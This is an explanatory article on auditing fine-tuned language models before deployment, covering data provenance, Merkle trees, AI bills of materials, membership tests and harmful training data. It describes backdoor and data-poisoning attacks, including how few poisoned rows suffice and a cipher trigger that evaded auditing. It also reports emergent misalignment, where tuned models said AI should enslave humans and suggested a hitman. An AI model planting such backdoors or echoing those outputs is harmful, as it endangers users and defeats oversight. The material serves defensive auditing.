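# Security audits of fine-tuned language models before deployment: data, code, logs and checkpoints

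## What a fine-tuning run consists of and what an audit of it checks

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Companies do it to fit a general model to one job, such as answering customers or writing code against an internal library. *LLM Fine-tuning*, a tutorial from the British academic supercomputing service Isambard, states that fine-tuning usually needs hundreds to low millions of examples, compared with trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text) for the original training.

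Because fine-tuning changes the model with so little material, anyone who can alter part of that material can change the model. A coding mistake or a swapped file can also change it. A normal quality test may miss the change because it measures how well the assistant answers support questions, and a tampered assistant may answer them very well. A security audit before deployment therefore covers the data, the training code, the logs and the saved files as well as the finished model.

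### One run from start to finish

Suppose a firm wants an assistant for its customer-support desk. It downloads an open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts). The model's maker has already trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The firm trains the model further on 20,000 past support conversations in batches of 32, adjusting the weights once per batch. Each adjustment is a step, so one pass through the dataset, called an epoch, takes 20,000 / 32 = 625 steps. The firm trains for three epochs, or 1,875 steps.

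The downloaded model is the base model, meaning the model before the fine-tuning under audit. (Some papers, including *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), use "base" only for a model without instruction or safety training.) Besides the weights, the download includes a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens; some configuration files; usually a chat template, which is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads; and sometimes Python code that has to run before the model will load.

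The dataset begins as an export from the firm's ticket system. Staff clean it, perhaps add rows from an outside supplier, and convert it into a format that the training software accepts. The format can affect which text the model is trained on. In the library that Isambard uses, rows with separate prompt and completion fields train the model only on the completion, whereas rows stored as one block of text train it on everything, including the customers' complaints.

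Full fine-tuning would update all 8 billion weights, which by Isambard's estimate needs about 119 GiB of memory for weights and optimiser state alone. The firm instead trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the base model's own weights stay fixed. The method is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, training leaves W alone and learns two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), where r is small. The adapted layer then uses

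W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

with α a fixed scaling constant. For d = k = 4,096 and r = 16, A and B together hold 131,072 numbers against 16.8 million in W. Across every linear layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the model in Isambard's tutorial, the same rank gives 41,943,040 trainable weights out of 8,072,204,288, or 0.52%.

The adapter matrix B starts at zero, so the adapted model behaves identically to the base model before the first training step. Training can then change its behavior substantially, even if the adapter has only half a percent as many parameters as the base. *LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, found that adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning does on small and medium-sized datasets. An auditor therefore can't infer from a small adapter file that fine-tuning changed the model only slightly.

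The training script may be a few dozen lines long. It sets the rank r, the batch size, the number of steps, and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. It also depends on other people's software. Isambard pins exact versions of eight packages for training, and each of those depends on more. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) started from 48 open-source projects across the AI stack, of which training is one part, and found 11,508 packages.

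During the run, the software logs the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the training text) and saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state at a given step. A full checkpoint also holds the optimiser state, the running averages that training needs to resume where it stopped. With the tutorial's settings, which log the loss every 10 steps and save a checkpoint every 100, the firm's run would produce 187 loss readings and 18 checkpoints before the final save.

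The firm next converts the finished adapter for deployment. The adapter takes up a few hundred megabytes, against about 16 GiB for the full model, and is useless without its base. The firm can ship it separately or merge it into the base permanently by adding (α/r)·BA to W. In Isambard's tutorial, the adapter trains against a copy of the base compressed to 4 bits per weight and then merges into a 16-bit copy, so the merged model has a combination of weights that was never run during training. The firm may also compress the result again to make it cheaper to run.

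The release step uses two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint computed from a file. The definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires that finding two different inputs with the same hash be infeasible. A digital signature lets a named party vouch for a particular hash. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, it assures that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. A manifest lists every file in a dataset or release with its hash.

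### Who or what can do harm

| Stage | What the firm holds at the end of it | Who or what can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Weights, tokenizer, template, loading code | The model's publisher; a mix-up of versions |
| Dataset | 20,000 rows in a training format | A data supplier; a customer, if the firm trains for others; an insider; a wrong export |
| Code and settings | A script, its settings, installed packages | A compromised package; an insider; a wrong learning rate |
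| Machines | A completed run with its log | A thief with stolen credentials; an insider |
| Checkpoints | The adapter and the intermediate saves | Anyone with write access to the storage; a choice of the wrong step |
| Conversion and release | Merged or compressed files, with a manifest | An insider; a compromised package; a merge into the wrong base |

An outside data supplier can carry out data poisoning by placing examples in the training data that make the trained model misbehave. The aim is often a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, the firm's assistant might answer everybody correctly until a message mentions a certain product code, and then send that customer to a fraudulent refund page. Li and colleagues list long text templates, topics and cues in another language among the triggers that researchers have used.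 A supplier may not need to alter many rows, since *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports a successful attack on a code-writing model with 200 altered rows in 20,000.

The base model can be poisoned before the user downloads it. NIST (2025) calls this model poisoning and cites research in which backdoors survived the user's own fine-tuning. The code downloaded with the model can also be malicious. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) considers a publisher whose loading code runs inside the victim's ordinary training job. The publisher later queries the finished service to try to recover secrets from the private training data.

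When a company sells fine-tuning as a service, the attacker may be a customer. The customer uploads the data, the company trains the model on it, and the customer then asks the tuned model for help that the original would refuse. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) assembled eight attacks of this kind in which each training row looked harmless on its own. Many of the tuned models also looked fairly safe under direct questioning. In one attack, the model gave harmful answers only when the questioner wrote in a cipher it had learned from the training rows.

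People who may have no interest in the model can still compromise a fine-tuning run through the software packages it uses. In March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package with more than 95 million monthly downloads that is used to call language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*, the malware in one version ran whenever any Python process started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM, and the malware collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later compromise of the same package that also stole credentials at Python startup. Stealing credentials doesn't change the model, but a thief with the firm's cloud keys may be able to overwrite a dataset or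 a checkpoint.

An insider, such as an engineer with write access, can change rows of the training data after the review, alter a setting or swap the model file before release, possibly under the firm's own signature. An insider can also edit the weights directly. Li and colleagues describe a method that plants a backdoor this way with about 15 samples, but in their tests, weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models were much less effective on modern ones.

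Many problems in a fine-tuning run involve no attacker. An adapter typically needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines Lab's documentation warns that people often keep the old value by mistake. Isambard switches off packing, the joining of several short examples into one sequence, because without suitable software the model can read across the boundary between unrelated examples. In the support data, the model could then use one customer's conversation as context for another's. Even clean data and correct code can produce what Li and colleagues call safety alignment drift, a general shift in what the model refuses that needs no trigger. In some of their experiments, purely benign samples caused it.

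### How to read a check's success rate

A check on training rows will miss some bad rows and flag some good ones. Its detection rate, or recall, is the share of bad rows that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of good rows that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged rows that are bad, which depends heavily on how rare bad rows are.

If 200 of the firm's 20,000 rows are poisoned, a scanner with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 180 of them and 198 of the 19,800 good rows, so its precision is just under half. If only 20 rows are poisoned, the same scanner flags 18 of them and about 200 good rows, and its precision falls to about one in twelve.

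The same terms apply to checks on whole training jobs. Egler and colleagues gave an AI agent the dataset, the original model and the tuned one, and asked it for a risk score. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the agent's best configuration caught 56.2% of the adversarial jobs. The false-positive rate is a rough estimate because it comes from 100 audits of five harmless models, 20 audits each. A rate of 1% is therefore a single false alarm, and five other harmless models might well have given a different rate.

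### Four questions

An audit of the firm's run has four things to find out:

1. Was the input acceptable?
2. Was the run the one that the firm approved?
3. Is the released file the one that the run produced?
4. Does the model behave?

Approving a dataset doesn't show that the model was trained on it. Suppose reviewers read all 20,000 conversations in a file, approve them and record the file's hash. If an engineer then runs the training script with an old path in it, the model is trained on last year's export, which is full of customers' phone numbers, instead of the approved file.

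The wrong model can be released even if the training run was correct. Suppose the script loads the right data and completes its 1,875 steps with the approved settings, but a colleague releases the checkpoint from step 1,100, or merges the adapter into a newer version of the base model. The run log would contain no sign of either mistake. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no dependency tool enforces the pairing of an adapter with its exact base, and that a wrong pairing gives undefined behaviour. There may not be an error message.

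A matching hash shows only that two files are the same. If the reviewers missed the supplier's 200 rows, a correctly executed training run will still produce the backdoor, and the released file will match the trained one bit for bit. The hash also helps little with the second question. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a backdoored checkpoint with valid signed records. Repeating the run elsewhere and comparing hashes would not expose the attack, because two honest runs of the same procedure also produce different weights.

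An auditor also cannot infer from a model's good behaviour that its fine-tuning run was sound. The assistant may pass every test while its training data contain phone numbers that no test question happened to draw out. The tests may also have run on the wrong file. Li and colleagues describe an attack in which the published full-precision model behaves normally and the malicious behaviour appears only after a user compresses it. A firm that downloads such a model, tests it and then compresses it for deployment would have a clean result for a file that its customers never use.

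### Three auditors with different access

A firm that trains on its own machines can inspect everything in the table above except how the base model was made. Its difficulty is keeping the audit independent, because the people and systems that produce the records may be the ones under suspicion.

If the firm sends its 20,000 conversations to an outside training provider, it can still examine them as closely as before, but it must rely on the provider's records to check whether the approved settings were used. If the provider also hosts the tuned model and never hands over a file, the firm has nothing to hash. It must then judge the model's behaviour from its text output, which Li and colleagues call black-box access, or at best from the probabilities of its output tokens, which they call grey-box access. Detection methods are generally weaker with either kind of access.

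A downloader who finds the firm's adapter on a public site is in nearly the opposite position, able to inspect the weights, the tokenizer, the template and any loading code. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts all of these among the places where harm can enter at release. If the base model is public, the downloader can also run it and compare it with the fine-tuned model. A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the firm released, but not that they are the ones it trained. The downloader has to rely on the firm's own account of the data and the training run.

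Missing training data also weakens the behaviour tests. The auditing agent of Egler and colleagues exposed the cipher attack by reading three training rows, working out the cipher from them and then questioning the model in that cipher. Someone who has only downloaded the model can't work out the cipher this way, because they don't have the training rows.

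## Tracing where the training data came from

An auditor needs to know where the 20,000 rows came from before judging whether they were acceptable. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) defines data provenance as the detailed record of where the data came from and how it was transformed before training. A fine-tuning dataset often mixes several sources, and each needs its own record. Suppose 15,000 of the firm's rows come from its ticket system and 3,000 from an outside supplier, and that staff had a language model write the other 2,000 to cover rare complaints.

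### What the record should hold

| Entry | Ticket export | Supplier's rows | Generated rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Database query and date range | Supplier's name and its own sources | Exact model and version, its system prompt, any earlier fine-tuning |
| Collector and date | Engineer who ran the export | Supplier's batch number and delivery date | Staff member who ran the model |
| Licence | Firm's terms of service | Contract and permitted uses | Terms of use of the model |
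| Consent | What customers agreed to | Supplier's evidence of consent | Consent for any customer text in the prompts |
| Transformations | Each script, with row counts before and after | The same | The same, including any filter on the answers |
| Approval | Name and date | Name and date | Name and date |

If somebody breaks into the supplier's systems next year, the firm can use the origin entries to find the 3,000 affected rows. The row counts help an auditor check the cleaning. If 15,412 tickets went into the duplicate filter and 15,000 came out, the firm should be able to show the 412 duplicates it removed. The licence matters even when nothing is wrong with the text, because a supplier may have the right to sell conversations for market research but not for training a model.

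Dataset publishers often leave the licence entry blank. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023 and found that popular hosting sites gave no licence for about 70% of them. That figure is three years old, but a firm that downloads a public dataset should still expect to have to trace the licence on its own.

### Fixing the dataset before training

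Once reviewers have approved the rows, the firm has to make sure that nobody changes them before the run. A hash of the whole file would reveal any change. A Merkle tree, which is a hierarchy of hashes, does the same and also lets the firm prove that one row belongs to the set without showing the others. The firm builds the tree in four steps:

1. It hashes each row together with its provenance. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses lᵢ = H(xᵢ ∥ yᵢ ∥ metaᵢ), where H is the hash function, xᵢ the prompt, yᵢ the answer, and metaᵢ the source, the licence and a hash of the preprocessing record. The sign ∥ means that the pieces are joined end to end.
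2. It pairs neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, which turns 20,000 hashes into 10,000.
3. It repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. If a level has an odd number of hashes, the last one moves up alone. The levels shrink from 10,000 to 5,000, 2,500, 1,250, 625, 313, 157, 79, 40, 20, 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1.
4. It signs and dates the root before training starts.

To prove to an auditor that a particular conversation is in the set, the firm hands over that row and the neighbouring hash at each level. The auditor hashes the row, combines the result with the first neighbour, hashes again, and repeats this up to the top. If the last hash equals the signed root, the row was in the set. A tree for 20,000 rows has 15 levels above the rows, so 15 hashes are enough (2¹⁴ is only 16,384, while 2¹⁵ is 32,768). With SHA-256, a common hash function with 32-byte outputs, they take up 480 bytes.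 IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft internet standard, calls this sequence of hashes an inclusion proof. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) gives the general rule of log₂ n hashes for n documents, so a dataset a thousand times larger would need only about ten more.

HOL's *HCS-27*, a specification for tamper-evident logs, puts one prefix before each entry and a different one before each pair of hashes, so that no one can pass off a hash from the middle of the tree as an entry. Short rows also need a random number, or nonce, added before hashing. Otherwise, someone who saw the hash of a row containing little more than a phone number could try every possible phone number until one matched.

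The signed root is only useful if the training program checks it. In the design from *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on audio data, the training program verifies the root before loading anything and aborts on a mismatch. That check would have stopped the engineer whose script loaded last year's export. The firm may also publish the root in an append-only log, so that it can't later replace the dataset and claim it had approved the new one all along. When an outside provider does the training, *OVIG* (2026) has the model's owner publish roots for both the starting model and the dataset before the provider begins.

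Some firms won't show an auditor even a few rows of their training data. For these cases, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proposes a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a checker verify a statement without seeing the data behind it. The trainer proves that each batch came from the dataset it committed to, and can also prove that it kept to a quota, such as a maximum share of one language. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses such proofs to show users that a designated authority authenticated the model's training dataset.

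Like any hash, all these methods, including the zero-knowledge proofs, can show that the rows haven't changed since the firm hashed them, but not that the rows were sound at the time. If the supplier invented a licence, the firm would sign it along with everything else. An inclusion proof can show that a customer's conversation is in the set, but 15 hashes from an ordinary Merkle tree can't show that it is absent. A search for her exact text would miss a copy with one character changed.

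### Formats that carry the record with the model

The firm's records are of little use to a customer or outside auditor if they stay in an internal spreadsheet. The firm can share them as an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable inventory of the datasets, models and software used to build an AI system. An AIBOM extends the software bill of materials, which lists the components of an ordinary program. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI systems too.

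*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers extended SPDX. By May 2024, 92 people had taken part in 82 meetings and considered 103 possible fields. SPDX 3.0 has an AI profile with 20 fields and a Dataset profile with 18. The Dataset profile covers most of the table above, including sources, suppliers, collection, preprocessing, sensitive data and anonymisation. The group prioritised adoption over completeness and made only six of the 18 dataset fields compulsory, so a valid record can leave the other twelve empty.

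The group tested the format by comparing it with regulations and standards, mapping it to six industrial uses, interviewing ten practitioners and trying it at one multinational company. In the company trial, the fields covered the ethics and legal checklists and could be used to generate parts of a model card, the summary that developers publish with a model. These tests show that the format has room for the right information, but not whether people fill it in truthfully.

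*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed AI bill of materials (AIBOM) designed at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The team found that many entries depended on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and that filling in the form by hand was unsustainable at scale. They then tried it on the laboratory's internal language-model service and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models, where many questions required information that the publisher had never released. In response, they added a source type, link, confidence level and notes to each field, and accepted "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer, which is more useful to an auditor than a confident entry with no source.

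Signed attestations tie a record to a particular file. An attestation is a signed statement about how someone produced a file, and it contains the file's hash, so nobody can move it to another file unnoticed. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list six things that a training attestation should cover:

- the datasets, with versions or hashes and the rules for sampling from them
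- the training code and its configuration
- the software environment
- the training settings and random seeds
- the type of hardware and its drivers
- the start and end times, a checksum of the logs and the hashes of the output files

A separate CycloneDX inventory describes the release, including its file format and security scan results. Before a model enters a trusted environment, an automatic gate checks both documents and allows, quarantines or blocks the model. For the firm, the attestation would link the Merkle root of the 20,000 rows to the hash of the finished adapter. Tan and colleagues present a design and a test plan but no results yet, and they concede that the gate can't fully detect a subtle backdoor.

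In both schemes, the record is only as reliable as the person or program that writes it. *Atlas* (2025) automates some of the record-keeping with a small program that runs beside the training pipeline, watches for changes and writes signed records in the format of C2PA, a standard for tracing the history of digital content. A tamper-evident log stores the records, and a hardware feature of Intel processors attests to the computing environment. This makes it harder for an engineer to write a false account of the run afterwards, but the program can't observe what the supplier did before delivery.

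*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extends CycloneDX and reports the most impressive figures for an AIBOM: 98.7% reproducibility, 96.2% precision in matching software to known vulnerabilities and a 63% cut in manual oversight. These figures come from a simulated medical research environment that ran XGBoost, a decision-tree method. XGBoost models are far smaller and easier to reproduce than language models, so the 98.7% doesn't carry over to fine-tuning.

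### Why the generating model belongs in the record

For the 2,000 generated rows, reading every row may not be enough. A model can pass on its traits through text that seems to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open models:

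1. A system prompt tells one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves cats. The teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter throws out every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A second copy, the student, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers. It never sees the prompt about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each, and count how often the answer contains "cat".

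The effect can be large, but it depends on the system prompt. With wolves as the favourite, the untuned Qwen model mentioned them in 8.9% of answers. After training with a rank-32 adapter, the student mentioned them in 50.4% when the test used the same default system prompt as training. When the researchers removed that prompt, the share dropped to 12.9%. An auditor who tests the firm's assistant with a different system prompt from the training one could therefore miss an inherited trait.

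Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middle adapter ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, and concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. More distinct examples made transfer stronger, and full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more of them than a rank-2 adapter.

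The firm's run uses a small adapter and 20,000 rows, which is similar to these experiments. But all the rows in the experiments came from the teacher, compared with only a tenth of the firm's, so we can't estimate from these results how much the firm's assistant would inherit from the teacher.

The generating model's family matters a great deal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between the unrelated Qwen and OLMo families. For example, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo model named cats in 1.2% of answers, against 2.0% before training. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between different models, but it was usually far weaker than when teacher and student were the same model. They used small Pythia models and compared each student with control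 students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students beat every control, and among those the median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A few of these mismatched pairs still showed large gains, up to 61.1 points. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer with full fine-tuning, so avoiding adapters does not guarantee safety.

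Data generated by another model can pass on traits that might harm the firm, such as a backdoor, as well as mostly harmless ones, such as a fondness for cats. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student model on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In another test, the number sequences came from a teacher that the researchers had steered towards cheating at chess. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untuned model and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from unsteered or randomly steered teachers.

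Those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than finished text. A firm that uses a model to write example conversations normally has only the text. In an experiment closer to that case, the same group trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer 11,000 unrelated everyday instructions, and trained a student on only the text of the answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.

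The entry "written by an AI model" is therefore too vague for the audit. The firm needs the exact model and version to check whether the generator shares a base with the assistant. It also needs the system prompt, since in the experiments with cats and wolves the prompt alone created the trait. Using a generator from another family lowers the risk, though less reliably for prose than for numbers. Feng and colleagues describe a variant called phantom transfer, in which preferences passed between unrelated models through filtered answers to ordinary instructions. Later work found subtle traces of the preference in those answers, which human readers and AI judges could often identify, so careful reading still helps in such cases. If the record is missing, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) offers a way to identify an inherited trait from the student's adapter without the training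 data.

### Testing for known documents from outside

Someone who can't see the dataset may still be able to find out whether it contained particular documents. A publisher might suspect that the firm's supplier copied the publisher's troubleshooting guides. The publisher has a much stronger test if it prepared the guides for one before releasing them.

In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) hide marks in documents as sequences of invisible Unicode characters. Each mark consists of a cue and a reply, placed in different passages. A model trained on enough marked documents learns to continue the cue with the reply. The auditor later sends the model passages that contain the cue and checks the output for the reply, which requires only ordinary access to the chatbot.

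The test includes a control against false accusations. A trusted third party gives the publisher K possible marks. The publisher picks one at random to put in the documents and leaves the rest unused, and the third party records the choice so it can't be changed later. In the audit, the publisher tries all K marks and ranks them by how often the reply appears. If the model was not trained on the documents, the chosen mark is no different from the others and has a k/K chance of ranking in the top k. With 100 marks, if the chosen mark must rank first to count as a detection, the false-positive rate is at most 1%.

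Li, Eichler and colleagues tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models, mostly with 40 marked documents among 1,000. They detected 96.7% of the marks, or 29 out of 30, and the unused marks produced no replies in more than 100,000 attempts. The test can work even if individual prompts often fail. In the weakest case, with 30 marked news articles, a single prompt produced the reply only 3.9% of the time, but the estimated chance of every prompt failing was below 1%.

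The main assumption is that nobody deliberately removes the marks. They survived six standard data-cleaning pipelines, but anyone who knows about the marks can easily filter out the invisible characters. A firm might do this innocently, to guard against hidden text. Removal makes the test miss more cases but doesn't raise the rate of false accusations. The evidence comes from adapter training, and full fine-tuning may weaken the signal.

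If the publisher didn't mark its guides, it has to rely on statistical tests of membership. These use the fact that a model tends to predict text better if it has trained on it. A common measure is perplexity. For a passage of L tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) · Σ log p(token | preceding tokens))

and a low value means that the model found the passage easy to predict. Another measure, Min-K%, looks only at the least predictable tokens. An unusual part number is hard to guess for a model that has never seen it.

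*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) turns such measures into a formal test. The method splits each document into chunks, computes several measures per chunk and combines them with a formula fitted on documents known to be in or out of the training data. It then merges the chunk scores into one document score, so that a few telling passages can still count in a long document. Comparing this score with those of documents that were certainly not in the training data gives a p-value, the probability that an unused document would score at least as high. A further procedure lists suspicious documents at a chosen false discovery rate. At a rate of 10%, on average no more than a tenth of the documents on the list would be there by mistake.

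This test needs more access than the marks do. The auditor needs the model's probability for each token, which a chatbot that returns only text doesn't provide. For fine-tuning data, the auditor must also be able to query the base model.

The error guarantees also depend on exchangeability: the comparison documents must be like the suspected ones in everything but possible use in training. This is hard to arrange after the fact. In one case study by Niu and colleagues, the books presumed to be in the training data appeared in or before 2021 and the comparison books in 2023, so a test could separate the two groups by age. The case studies on fine-tuning avoid this problem by withholding records from the same collection, but an outside publisher can do so only if it has similar guides that it never released. With marks, the random choice makes the comparison fair, which is why Li, Eichler and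 colleagues consider them better evidence.

Both methods start from documents that the auditor already has. The publisher can test for its own guides, but a downloader who has never seen the supplier's 200 poisoned rows cannot test for them.

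## Inspecting training examples for harmful content

A firm that holds its own training data can read it directly rather than guess from outside which documents the model saw. Reviewers can check the provenance record to see where the 20,000 rows came from, but they have to inspect the rows to judge whether they would teach the model something harmful. This inspection has to come before the firm signs the dataset's hash.

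A few dozen harmful examples can be enough to do damage, and few reviewers will read 20,000 conversations to find them. An inspection therefore combines automatic checks of every example with human reading of a small part of the data.

### How few rows can do harm

In the best-known experiment on harmful training examples, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5, and measured the harmfulness rate as the share of replies that scored 5. Training five times on each of ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with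 fifty.

More recent small models are vulnerable too. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a similar test, which used ten harmful examples to train LoRA adapters for Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen-14B. After this training, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 72% to 79% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, the dataset contained only harmful rows, so the result doesn't show that ten such rows among 20,000 ordinary support conversations would have the same effect.

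For backdoors, dilution with good rows helps much less. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger phrase. They varied the number of poisoned rows and the amount of clean data, from 1,000 rows to 100,000. The number of poisoned rows largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and the amount of clean data hardly mattered. They summarised the measurements in a fitted formula:

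success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of rows and β the number of poisoned ones. With 20 poisoned rows, the formula gives a success rate of 61% in a dataset of 1,000 rows, 53% in one of 20,000 and 49% in one of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit similar data, so the exact percentages are unreliable. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor that switched the answer to German. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned rows to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 rows. A plausible reason is that the clean rows never contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't teach the model to ignore it.

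The title of that paper refers mainly to pretraining, the original training on web-scale text. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents, but not 100, were enough to make every one of them produce gibberish after a trigger.

More complicated behaviour seems to need far more poisoned documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports an attempt to plant backdoors in models that act as agents. With 2,500 or even 50,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the later training stages. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. Each setting had only one training run, but the gap from 250 documents is very large. Both pretraining results apply to the base model the firm downloads, while the fine-tuning results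 apply to its own 20,000 rows.

The number of rows needed also depends on the training settings and the size of the model. In the German experiment with 1,000 rows, Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned rows at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested two Qwen models with up to 50 poisoned rows, and the 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The larger model's accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 96.6% and 98.3%, so an ordinary quality test would not have revealed the problem. Auditors can't assume that a dataset is safe because it has fewer than some fixed number of bad rows.

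### Narrow data with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples in one subject can make it behave badly in others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code on more than 80% of test tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans and suggesting a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate for GPT-4.1 after the same fine-tuning was about 50%.

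Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It differs from the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues measured, because the models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. A test that only counts refusals could therefore miss the change.

One of their control experiments kept the insecure code but changed the user's request to ask explicitly for vulnerable code, for instance for teaching. Training on these rows did not cause similar misalignment. They suspect that the assistant's apparent intent affects what the model learns. Because the answers are the same in both datasets, a reviewer or classifier that sees only the answers can't tell the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

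Other groups have reproduced the effect in many models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), such rates shift substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects. The rates also depend on which questions are asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the 20% rate for GPT-4o comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate on a broader set of 48 was 6%.

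A few hundred rows of bad data can be enough to misalign a model, at least when the training set contains nothing else. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used sets of 5,900 rows of wrong advice on careers, cars and education. Training on a random 5% of the rows, or about 295, produced roughly as much misalignment as training on all of them. Training on 1%, or 59 rows, produced little.

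The evidence is weaker for datasets that mix correct and incorrect answers. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 rows in which 10% to 90% of the answers were correct. They conclude that performance and safety drop dramatically when just 10% of the rows are wrong, but in their results section they call the effects of 10% to 25% wrong data insignificant. Their plots are closer to the results section, with noticeable misalignment only when more than 75% of the rows are wrong. These inconsistencies make the paper an unsuitable basis for an audit threshold.

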